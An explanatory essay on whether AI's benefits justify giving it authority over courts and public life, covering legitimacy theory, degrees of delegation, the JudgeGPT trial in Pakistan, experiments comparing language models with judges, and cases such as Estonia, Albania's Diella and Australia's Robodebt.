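# Can the benefits of AI justify giving it authority over courts and public life?

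## What does it mean for an AI to have authority over courts and public life?

Courts and public agencies in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI). This includes large language models, which write text in answer to a request, and statistical tools that estimate, for instance, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), which compares current practice in judicial systems, found no model in which AI replaces human judges. The best-known story to the contrary, Estonia's "robot judge", came from misleading news reports, and the Estonian justice ministry formally denied it.

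AI systems are fast and cheap, and some people conclude that they should have authority over at least part of what courts decide. Others propose the same for public offices that set pensions or choose which taxpayers to audit. These proposals combine a factual question about how well the systems perform with a question about what gives anyone, human or machine, the right to make decisions that bind other people.

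### What a court does

A court settles disputes that the parties have not settled themselves. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant over unpaid rent. The judge establishes the facts, such as whether the tenant paid, applies the law, gives reasons, and issues an order that binds both sides whether or not they agree.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) compared a judge with a baseball umpire and an official who ranks cattle at an agricultural fair. All three have to be impartial, but only the judge works within an institution designed to assure the people affected a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Fuller thought that a ruling must therefore meet a standard of rationality that we don't expect of an election result. A litigant takes part in a case only by arguing, so he thought a ruling that makes no pretence of being rational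 turns her participation into a farce.

A court that issues a binding order is exercising authority, the claimed right to make decisions that others must obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes this from bare power and from expertise. Bare power works through threats and offers, as when a robber with a knife takes a wallet without claiming that the victim owes it to him. Expertise works through advice, which gives people a reason to believe something but leaves them free to ignore it. Authority gives people a duty to act, and most philosophers think this duty is "content-independent", meaning that it comes from who issued the order, not from the order's merits. A tenant who loses in court has to leave the flat even if she thinks the judge misread the lease and a professor of housing law agrees with her. She has this duty whether or not bailiffs come to enforce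 it. She can appeal, but she can't treat the ruling as just another opinion.

This shows why accuracy alone does not make someone a judge. The professor may understand leases better than any judge, but she cannot order an eviction. An AI system that predicted the correct ruling every time would seem to be in the same position.

### Legitimacy and the two ways of judging it

People use the word "legitimate" in two senses, and arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between them. Power has normative legitimacy if it is rightfully held and exercised, whatever people believe about it. It has perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it believe its exercise is rightful. The second sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that people may believe in an order because it is old, because they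 have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality.

People can believe that a power has the right to rule when it doesn't. Imagine a village that has for generations taken its quarrels to the head of one family. Everyone accepts his rulings as binding, but he secretly sells them to whichever side pays more. He has no normative legitimacy, despite his complete perceived legitimacy. The villagers themselves would agree if they knew he was selling his rulings.

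An institution can also benefit people while they doubt its right to govern them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points to social media companies, which greatly widened access to speech while the public kept asking what right a handful of firms had to set the rules for it. He thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same crisis of legitimacy. A survey in which most people say they trust an AI judge would be evidence of perceived legitimacy, but it would leave open whether the judge had any right to rule.

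What, then, makes power rightful? Two families of answers matter most for courts.

Instrumentalism is the view that a decision procedure is legitimate because of its results. An instrumentalist would choose between two criminal courts by comparing how many innocent people each convicts and how many guilty people each lets go, and perhaps what each costs. If a different procedure did better on those measures, it would have the better claim to rule.

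Proceduralism is the view that a decision procedure is legitimate because of how it treats people, regardless of its results. A proceduralist asks whether the accused could hear the case against her and answer it before someone with no stake in the outcome. In its pure form, the view holds that a decision reached by the right procedure is legitimate even if another procedure would have produced a better decision. Many philosophers hold a mixed view, in which legitimacy depends on both the results and how people are treated.

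Due process is the set of procedural protections that the state owes a person before it takes her liberty, property or benefits: notice of the case, a hearing and an impartial judge. The European version is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe's *Right to a fair trial (Article 6)* sets out. It entitles anyone involved in a civil or criminal case to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an "independent and impartial tribunal" established by law. Article 6 requires a reasonable time in the same sentence as a proper tribunal, so it is hard to treat speed as a mere convenience.

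Civil liberties are freedoms that the state may not remove at will, such as freedom from arbitrary detention and from general surveillance. They limit what the state may ordinarily do to a person, whereas due process governs how it may do it. A government that detained everyone an accurate program classed as dangerous would violate a civil liberty, even if it ran the hearings carefully.

### A ladder of delegation

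Officials can hand more or less of their work to a machine, but people who talk about "AI judges" tend not to distinguish between these degrees. Several examples below come from Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) urged judges to adopt AI but argued that no court should impose a machine's ruling on people who have not agreed to it.

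1. Clerical help. A system transcribes a hearing, translates a statement or puts the events of a case in date order. Vos counts these among the chores that language models already do well.
2. Research and drafting. A judge asks a legal research program for the relevant precedents, or has it shorten a long-winded passage. China's "Smart Courts", which *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) describes, have used AI in this way for case-law searches and document processing. In England and Wales, official guidance tells judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they use it.
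3. A recommendation to a judge. The system proposes an answer to the very question the judge has to decide, and the judge accepts or rejects it. A risk score that goes to a judge who is deciding on bail belongs here. So does China's system for criminal sentencing, which, as Vos describes it, keeps a human in the process.
4. A default ruling that a human may review. The machine's answer takes effect unless a person changes it. A court might send both sides of an injury claim a machine's assessment of the damages, binding after a month if neither side asks for a judge. The nearest working scheme is private. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then tests the reasoning. Since a person reviews each draft, the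 scheme falls a little short of a true default.
5. A final ruling. The machine's answer binds the parties and no human can reverse it. A small-claims court with neither a judge nor an appeal to one would be the pure case. The online marketplace eBay comes closest in sheer volume: on the figures that Vos repeats, it decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But eBay is a company running its own marketplace, and its users chose to trade there. Nobody chooses to be a defendant.

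AI-directed governance means that an AI system's output settles public or legal decisions, formally or in practice. An AI that does no more than recommend a ruling is an adviser, and the judge keeps the authority. This changes when the AI's ruling takes effect by default, because the parties may then have to obey an order that no person has considered.

Another common scale is coarser. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, took it from the debate about military drones and applied it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the system selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it constantly sorts through the data and issues recommendations or even court summonses on its own, but officials can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does everything and nobody can step in. On the ladder, a recommendation to a judge keeps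 the human in the loop, a default ruling puts the human on the loop, and a final ruling takes the human out of the loop.

The scale records the person's position but not how much she understands. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex for anyone to put into words, and an official who faces one may be poorly equipped to second-guess it, whatever her formal powers. He uses the term "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. Algocracy does not require machines to seize power, and he argues that it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good.

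### How authority can move without a change in the law

Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem in this area. His example is a judge who receives 1,000 decisions with a machine's recommendation on each. At half an hour per case, checking them properly would take 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work. Vos expects the pressure of time and money to push the judge into approving the machine's recommendations.

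The formal rules are still the same at that point. The statute names the judge as the decision-maker, the official guidance holds her personally responsible, and she signs every order. But the outcome for each party now depends on the machine's output unless the judge happens to notice something. The machine's recommendation has become the default ruling without any legislature voting for that change.

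AI could also gain authority through consent. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicted that courts will at first use machine decisions only where the parties agree, and that agreement will "rapidly become automatic" once people see how much time and money these decisions save. Consent that everyone gives by habit is a weak safeguard, particularly if people who refuse have to queue for a human judge.

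These are predictions by an experienced judge, and the research to date gives them little support. Arthur Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the literature on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so judges do not appear to be simply deferring to risk scores. The temptation to defer is surely greater with a language model, which can supply a whole judgment ready to sign, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to work out the ruling and write the reasons. Dyevre also found large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice, so there is not yet much evidence to justify either confidence or alarm.

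### The dispute

The case for giving AI authority begins with the people whom courts now fail. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a Difference a Year Makes* (2025), a speech by Vos, compares a machine's answer in minutes with a wait of perhaps two years for a judge. For a tenant without heating or an injured worker without wages, a correct ruling after two years may be worth very little, and many people cannot afford to seek one at all. Human judges also have biases, some unconscious, and Vos warns against holding AI to a standard that nobody applies to people. He once thought that people would never accept a machine's decision on an intimate matter, but in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* he conceded that some might prefer one even for the custody of a child, because it would take the emotion out. If machines came to rule at least as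 accurately as judges, at almost no cost, for anyone who asked, insisting on a human judge would subject litigants to delay and wrong decisions for the sake of a principle that many of them do not share.

Opponents can accept all of these claims about performance and still refuse to give AI this authority. People go to court to challenge decisions made against them, often by the state. A government may use AI to set the amount of a pension, as Vos put it in Edinburgh, but a final judicial decision is the citizen's last chance to challenge what the government did. If a machine makes that decision too, the citizen's protection against the state depends on a system that the state chose and paid for. A wrong ruling at this stage usually stands, since no parliament will change the law to correct one claimant's damages. A good record also does not give an AI system the right to decide, just as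 the best-informed adviser in the country has no right to give her neighbours orders. Abiri makes the same point about AI systems when he separates performance from authorization. On this view, even a flawless machine would need someone with the right to appoint it, and the person who lost would still have a claim to a hearing before a tribunal that had to answer her arguments.

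## What benefits can AI bring to courts?

On 30 June 2026 the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases, more than twice as many as at the end of 2019. The magistrates' courts, which deal with lesser offences, had another 380,230. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) shows that the Crown Court has taken in more cases than it finished in every year since 2019.

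Some countries have far larger backlogs. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) puts Pakistan's backlog in 2024 at 2.26 million cases, about 82% of them in the trial courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In July 2023, India's law minister told parliament that the country had more than 50 million pending cases.

A defendant held in prison until her trial loses months of liberty, even if she is later acquitted. Witnesses forget what they saw or move away. In a civil case, a claimant who needs money now may settle for less than a court would have awarded. At the end of 2025, 21,002 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more, according to the Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026). The Law Society represents solicitors and was calling for more court funding,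 but it took the number from official statistics.

AI could shorten only part of this wait. In the three months to June 2026, 44% of Crown Court trials went ahead as planned, and 25% were "ineffective", which usually means the court had to find a new date. A program that drafts judgments cannot prevent a trial from being postponed because a witness is missing. AI might help more in the magistrates' courts, where half of the open cases in September 2025 fell under the Single Justice Procedure, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). Under that procedure, one magistrate decides a minor charge from the papers, without a hearing.

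### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best evidence that AI can speed up working courts comes from Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. When a judge types a question, the program searches 129,235 documents, nearly all of them Pakistani judicial opinions, and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model along with the question. The answer cites those passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check. JudgeGPT was designed for research and drafting, and the judge still makes the decision, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder of delegation.

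About half of Pakistan's trial judges signed up, 1,559 people from 118 district courts. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in judicial work. The course had six 90-minute evening lectures, with assignments, and taught judges to check for invented citations.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
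- 182 judges received the general course and no access to JudgeGPT.

The groups are uneven because demand for the tool was high and the academy wanted more judges to have the full package.

The JudgeGPT course greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Judges who took it logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the group without access. Judges who had the same tool but took the general course logged in only 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts than that group. A ministry that buys licences but skips the training will probably see little use of the tool.

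In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges in the comparison group, who did not have JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore measures what a tailored tool adds in a judiciary where many judges already use public chatbots.

### Where the 1,848 extra cases come from

Mehmood and colleagues found that courts with a typical number of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Pakistan's official records give totals for each district rather than each judge, so the researchers could not directly compare the output of the three groups.

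Instead they worked out each district's "exposure": the number of its judges whom they had assigned to JudgeGPT and the tool-specific course in the first wave, in March 2024, divided by the number of judges working there in 2023. They then asked whether districts with more exposure improved more in 2024 than districts with less. In simplified form, they estimated

cases resolved = β × exposure × (1 in 2024, 0 in earlier years) + district effect + year effect + controls + error.

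The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, such as Karachi having more cases than a rural district. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country at once. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. β is the number of extra cases a district would resolve if all its judges took the course, and it is estimated at 9,239, with a standard error of 600. Exposure in the median district was 20%, which gives 0.20 × 9,239 = 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the 29,201 that the average district resolves in a year. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1,600 to 2,100 cases.

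That interval covers only the uncertainty included in the model, and there are several reasons to trust the number less than the interval's narrow width suggests.

The researchers randomized which volunteers got the tool first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with many keen judges would have high exposure and might have sped up even without the tool. High- and low-exposure districts did not differ significantly before the trial, which reduces this concern. But the researchers have only one year of results after it, and their exposure measure leaves out another 492 judges who received the tool in September of that year. They also added the court records to their plan after registering the trial.

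Exposure is a share of judges, so it cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary table gives a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. If this is more than a misprint, a few districts with impossible values could be producing both the estimate and its small standard error. When the researchers replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, the effect was still positive, but with full controls it was significant only at the 10% level.

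The effect is also suspiciously large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3%, and the other judges' output didn't change, each trained judge must have resolved about 32% more cases than an average judge. But trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, or about five a week, and they reported no significant change in the hours they spent on research or administration. The trial is good evidence that an AI tool helps judges who are taught to use it well, but much weaker evidence for the 6.3% figure. The estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the courts $38.50 is similarly doubtful, because it is based on what it would cost to hire judges to resolve the extra cases.

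### Did the judges cut corners?

If a court clears its backlog by deciding cases badly, the losers might appeal more often. At typical exposure, however, the appeal rate, about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, fell by less than 1%, a change too small and uncertain to count as an improvement. These are appeals within the district courts. Reversals by the High Courts would be better evidence of whether the rulings were right, but they may take years to appear.

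The researchers also collected about 4,000 written opinions from the participating judges. Opinions from judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection program classed as AI-written. These opinions were no shorter or harder to read than the others, and the researchers found no increase in language biased against women or in favour of Muslims.

To judge quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the trial. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and the tool-specific course, against 42% for judges without access. Because a language model may well rate prose more highly when another language model has polished it, the researchers also asked two Pakistani lawyers to compare 90 pairs without knowing which opinion was which. The lawyers agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often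 as they agreed with each other (73%), so the model seems to be a fair stand-in for a lawyer. But the sample was small, and the improvement could still be due to chance.

The chat logs matter more for the question of authority. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when she files a family suit. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the answer and wanted help with the wording. In the remaining fifth or so, the judge asked the tool to do part of the judging. One described a quarrel between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. The judges did not have to follow the answers, and they had been warned about the tool's limits. Even so, a tool meant for research sometimes recommended rulings because judges asked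 it to.

### Would a machine follow the law more closely?

Supporters of AI judges also hope for better rulings. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested this by giving language models the same imaginary cases that other researchers had given to American federal judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put to 31 federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. On a strict view of law, only precedent should affect the result, but sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, and precedent had much less effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave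 more like a judge, for instance by telling it to take sympathy into account, but it kept treating sympathy as legally irrelevant.

The 31 judges were split across four versions, with about eight for each, so the human results are shaky. The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, is larger and has a more dramatic result. It compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a question of "choice of law", meaning which state's law governs a dispute that touches more than one state. *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, on the blog Lawtee, describes the case as one in which a passenger is hurt in a crash after a friend offers them a lift. Posner and Saran varied where the crash happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to use the law of the place where the crash happened, while a standard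 might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which takes more judgment.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

The experimenters decided which answers were correct by applying the governing doctrine to facts they had been given or had written. No appeal court ruled on these cases. This hardly matters under a rule, because the answer follows from where the crash happened. Under a standard, two careful judges can weigh the same connections differently, so the scoring may count a defensible ruling as a mistake. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the judges also made errors under the rule, where they did only slightly better than under the standard. Some of them may have taken less care over a hypothetical than they would over a real case. Even so, a litigant with a technical question and a clear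 rule would have had reason to prefer GPT-5.

### Is strict rule-following what we want from a judge?

Posner himself doubts it. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks experienced judges draw on a sense of fairness and social context that published opinions leave out. A model trained on those opinions learns only how judges officially explain their decisions.

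In a passage of *Judge AI* that the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, Posner and Saran count it as a strength that a judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally bad result. They also infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, since it ruled almost exactly as students did and professionals are presumably better than students. The language model Claude wrote a summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Posner and Saran edited. They inserted their own doubt that there are many cases in which strict rule-following is desirable.

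The inference from students is weak. Judges are surely better than students at running a trial or weighing a witness, but it doesn't follow that they are right to let a defendant's likeability affect an appeal on a point of law. A supporter of AI could say that courts are supposed to remove exactly this kind of bias. An unsympathetic defendant has the same legal rights as a sympathetic one, and she may seem unsympathetic only because she is awkward, foreign or poor.

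The experiments can't settle whether judges are right to depart from the law, because departures made out of mercy and out of prejudice look the same in the data. Telling them apart would require knowing whether they made the law's results more just, and people disagree about that. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that when the law gives a definite answer and we want that answer, a current language model may find it more reliably than a federal judge. Whether a court should always give that answer depends on what judges are for.

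### Consistency and objectivity

Dasha Pruss, of the University of Illinois Chicago, and the law professor Jessie Allen think it is a mistake to call a machine objective because it always gives the same answer, at least when judges use language models to find out what legal words mean.

Supporters of using language models to interpret legal texts mainly cite an American case from 2024. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a customer, and the court had to consider whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model what the word ordinarily means and wrote a separate opinion suggesting that other judges consider doing the same. Supporters argue that judges can use a model trained on billions of words of everyday language to learn how ordinary people would understand a text, which leaves less room for the judges' own preferences.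 There is some evidence for this from a study in which researchers asked 2,800 people whether things such as bicycles and ambulances count as vehicles. Language models' answers correlated well with the survey.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) assume for the sake of argument that a model could match public opinion closely, but object that the judge would still have to make choices. Suppose a sign in a park says "no vehicles", and a parent arrives with a pram. The judge must decide whether to ask what "vehicle" means in general, what it means on a park sign, or what harm the sign was meant to prevent. Each question could get a different answer, and no survey can determine which question the judge ought to ask. Pruss and Allen argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and they deny that polling a simulated public would make a ruling democratic.

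This objection is weaker against *Silicon Formalism*, where the experimenters had already fixed the doctrine and the facts. But in a real dispute, someone must first decide which facts the court accepts and which doctrine governs, and those decisions often determine who wins. If an AI system makes them, its consistency doesn't show that it makes them well. A system with a bad interpretation of a statute would apply it to every claimant in the country.

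### Bail: better predictions, unchanged results

Before language models, researchers used bail decisions to argue for AI in courts. At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction, such as whether the defendant will return to court. Researchers can compare these decisions with what later happened, without relying on anyone's opinion of the correct ruling.

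Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), found a way around this problem with records from New York City. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people lenient judges had released and had a program choose which of them to jail as well, until it was jailing as many people as a strict judge. They could then check how the rest had behaved. In their simulations, the program could reduce failures such as missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 40% fewer people without more failures.

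These numbers are for a program that makes the decisions itself, but in practice judges have received the scores and then decided for themselves. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia after the state gave judges risk scores, in a paper first circulated in 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

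One reason was that judges went easy on young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the program gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they think the young deserve less blame. A supporter of AI authority could conclude that judges wasted a good tool and that the program should have made the final decision. The judges may instead have been pursuing a second legitimate aim, which the program did not take into account. If so, some of what looks like human error in Kleinberg's study could also be disagreement about aims, though less of it, since bail decisions legally depend mainly on a prediction.

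The modest effects in Dyevre's review suggest that later research still finds smaller gains in practice than in simulations. The gains researchers calculate for a program acting alone poorly predict what happens when a judge reads its advice.

### Which results would support authority?

The JudgeGPT trial supports using AI to assist judges. The judges chose what to ask and which answers to accept, and part of the benefit may have come from their rejecting bad ones. The trial doesn't show how the courts would have done without them, so it isn't evidence for replacing judges with AI.

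The bail simulations and *Silicon Formalism* come closer to supporting AI authority, because in both, no human corrected the machine's answers. They would count in favour of letting a machine make final rulings on narrow questions where people agree on the aim and can check the answer. Choice of law under a clear rule might qualify, but sentencing does not if judges are right to consider blame as well as risk. The war crimes experiment counts for or against AI authority depending on whether one thinks sympathy has a place in an appeal, so it is weak evidence for either side.

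In a stronger test, a machine and a judge would both rule on the same real disputes, with messy evidence and incomplete papers, and experienced appeal judges would assess the rulings without knowing which came from the machine. The test would have to include cases with disputed facts, since neither of Posner and Saran's experiments required the model to decide which witness to believe.

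## What powers have governments and courts already given to machines, and what happened?

Courts have mostly given AI little authority. The best-documented cases of machines making decisions on their own come from welfare agencies in Australia and the American state of Michigan. Both used simple automated systems that applied fixed rules and were not AI in the modern sense. Some famous examples of AI in power, including a robot judge and a cabinet minister, involve much less power than the headlines suggested.

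### China's courts

In 2023 the courts of Shenzhen, China, introduced an AI-assisted system that covers case filing, document review, hearings and document drafting. The state newspaper China Daily (2025) reported that the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. This is a state media claim about one step in a case, so it is much weaker evidence than the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan.

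The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the national rule on what such systems may do, forbids AI to make a judicial decision in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may treat the output only as a reference, may refuse to use the tools at all, and remain responsible for the ruling. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this position in his March 2026 report to the national legislature, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

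The rule is judicial policy, not a statute, so the court that wrote it could presumably relax it. The atlas of AI in criminal justice kept by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists no Chinese legislation dedicated to AI in criminal proceedings.

The Supreme People's Court mostly encourages using AI for clerical work, research and drafting, such as sorting simple cases from complex ones, suggesting relevant laws and similar cases, and generating documents. But it also wants AI to warn when a ruling deviates from the usual standard, and it allows the people who supervise judges to use AI output as a reference. A judge who expects her superiors to see such a warning has a reason to rule as the program predicts, even though she is free to ignore it. Only research could show how often judges do this. If it is common, AI may have more influence in Chinese courts than the formal rule suggests.

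### The Estonian robot judge

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story the same month, and Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* relayed the details. The system would decide claims of less than €7,000, and the losing side could appeal to a human judge, which would have made its decisions default rulings on the ladder.

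Nearly three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice was still answering questions about an AI judge. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), it denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove names from published judgments.

The same correction contains a plan that deserves more attention than the robot judge did. The ministry thought Estonia could fully automate the order for payment, a simplified debt-collection procedure that about half of all civil cases go through. One department of one courthouse handles the procedure for the whole country, and software already tracks the deadlines and generates the documents, which need no signature.

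The machine would not need much intelligence for this. In this kind of procedure, a creditor states what she is owed, and the debtor can object and have a court look at the claim. If he does not object, the creditor gets her order. This is a sensible way to handle undisputed debts, provided the debtor received and understood the notice.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, and courts usually enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm made their AI arbitrator for construction disputes available on 3 November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025), though *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) dates its introduction to 2024.

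The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The parties are the first people to check its work, before an arbitrator reviews the draft award. They must also opt in, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* notes that a case otherwise follows the traditional procedure. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reported that the tool was still limited to these construction cases in February 2026.

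There seems to be no published count of the disputes the AI arbitrator has handled, so it is too early to call it a success or a failure. A count would be of little use unless we also knew how often the human arbitrators change the drafts. If they rarely do, the drafts may be excellent, or the arbitrators may be approving them without checking. The association could test this by including drafts with deliberate errors in a trial run and counting how many errors the arbitrators catch.

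Both sides have to choose the tool, so a good record in construction would support offering it to other willing parties, but would only weakly support imposing it on anyone.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and rid public tenders of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

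Rama has a serious argument for keeping people out of public purchasing. In an interview quoted in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he calls Albania a country of cousins, where officials struggle to be impartial, and says technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. Albania also hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU demands progress against corruption.

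Legally, however, Diella is probably not a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella. It instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", so he will have to answer for the system's decision if it ever chooses the winner of a tender. The constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government".

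In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had decided anything. Its use as an assistant has since grown, but this work, though useful, is clerical. In a video message reported in 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government credits it with more than 3 million interactions and help in issuing over 160,000 documents. A new version lets people ask for a service in ordinary language instead of searching for the right form.

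Diella's promised power over tenders was still a plan in late 2026. The government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee them, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In JavaNews' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, Rama describes procurement run entirely by AI as something his government is working on and hopes will succeed. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* that the government aims to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports his promise that people with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. That promise, if kept, may matter more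 than anything the two systems do, because a losing bidder could then find out why she lost.

Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society. They made their findings public on 16 December 2025, and a court placed the agency's two directors under house arrest, according to VoxNews' *How "Diella" was used by Kremlin propaganda to spread disinformation*. Prosecutors suspect senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets but had not yet indicted anyone. The investigation was continuing when Diella completed its first year, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

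Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the system. But it does weaken Rama's argument. Although a program has no relatives to favor, the people who build it, maintain it and write the conditions of each tender do, and someone who wants to rig a contract can approach them.

A smaller dispute concerns Diella's face. The actor Anila Bisha agreed to lend her image to the assistant on e-Albania, but she says she never agreed to its use for a minister, and she is suing for €1 million. In early 2026, a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's lawsuit to proceed. The government denies misusing her likeness.

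### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to claim money from people who had received welfare benefits. Officials had several names for the scheme, but Australians know it as Robodebt. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, followed a simple rule:

1. The program compared the yearly income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office with the income she had reported to Centrelink every fortnight.
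2. If the tax office had the higher figure, Centrelink sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct it.
3. If she did not reply, or could not produce old payslips or bank statements, the program spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights of the job.
4. It recalculated her benefits using this average and treated the difference as a debt. In some cases it added a 10% fee.
5. The government then collected the debt, for instance by taking her tax refund, cutting her current benefits or sending private debt collectors.

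Averaging made the debts wrong. For example, suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She earns A$1,508 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then gets no shifts for the other 13 and claims unemployment benefit. At roughly the late-2016 rates for a single person, she receives the full A$528.70 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. She reports everything correctly and earns nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing.

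Robodebt would have calculated:

average income = (13 × 1,508) ÷ 26 = A$754 a fortnight

reduction in benefit = 0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (754 − 254) = A$375 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 375 = A$4,875.

The program has assigned half of her wages to the months when she had no work. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work, which is often why they need the benefits.

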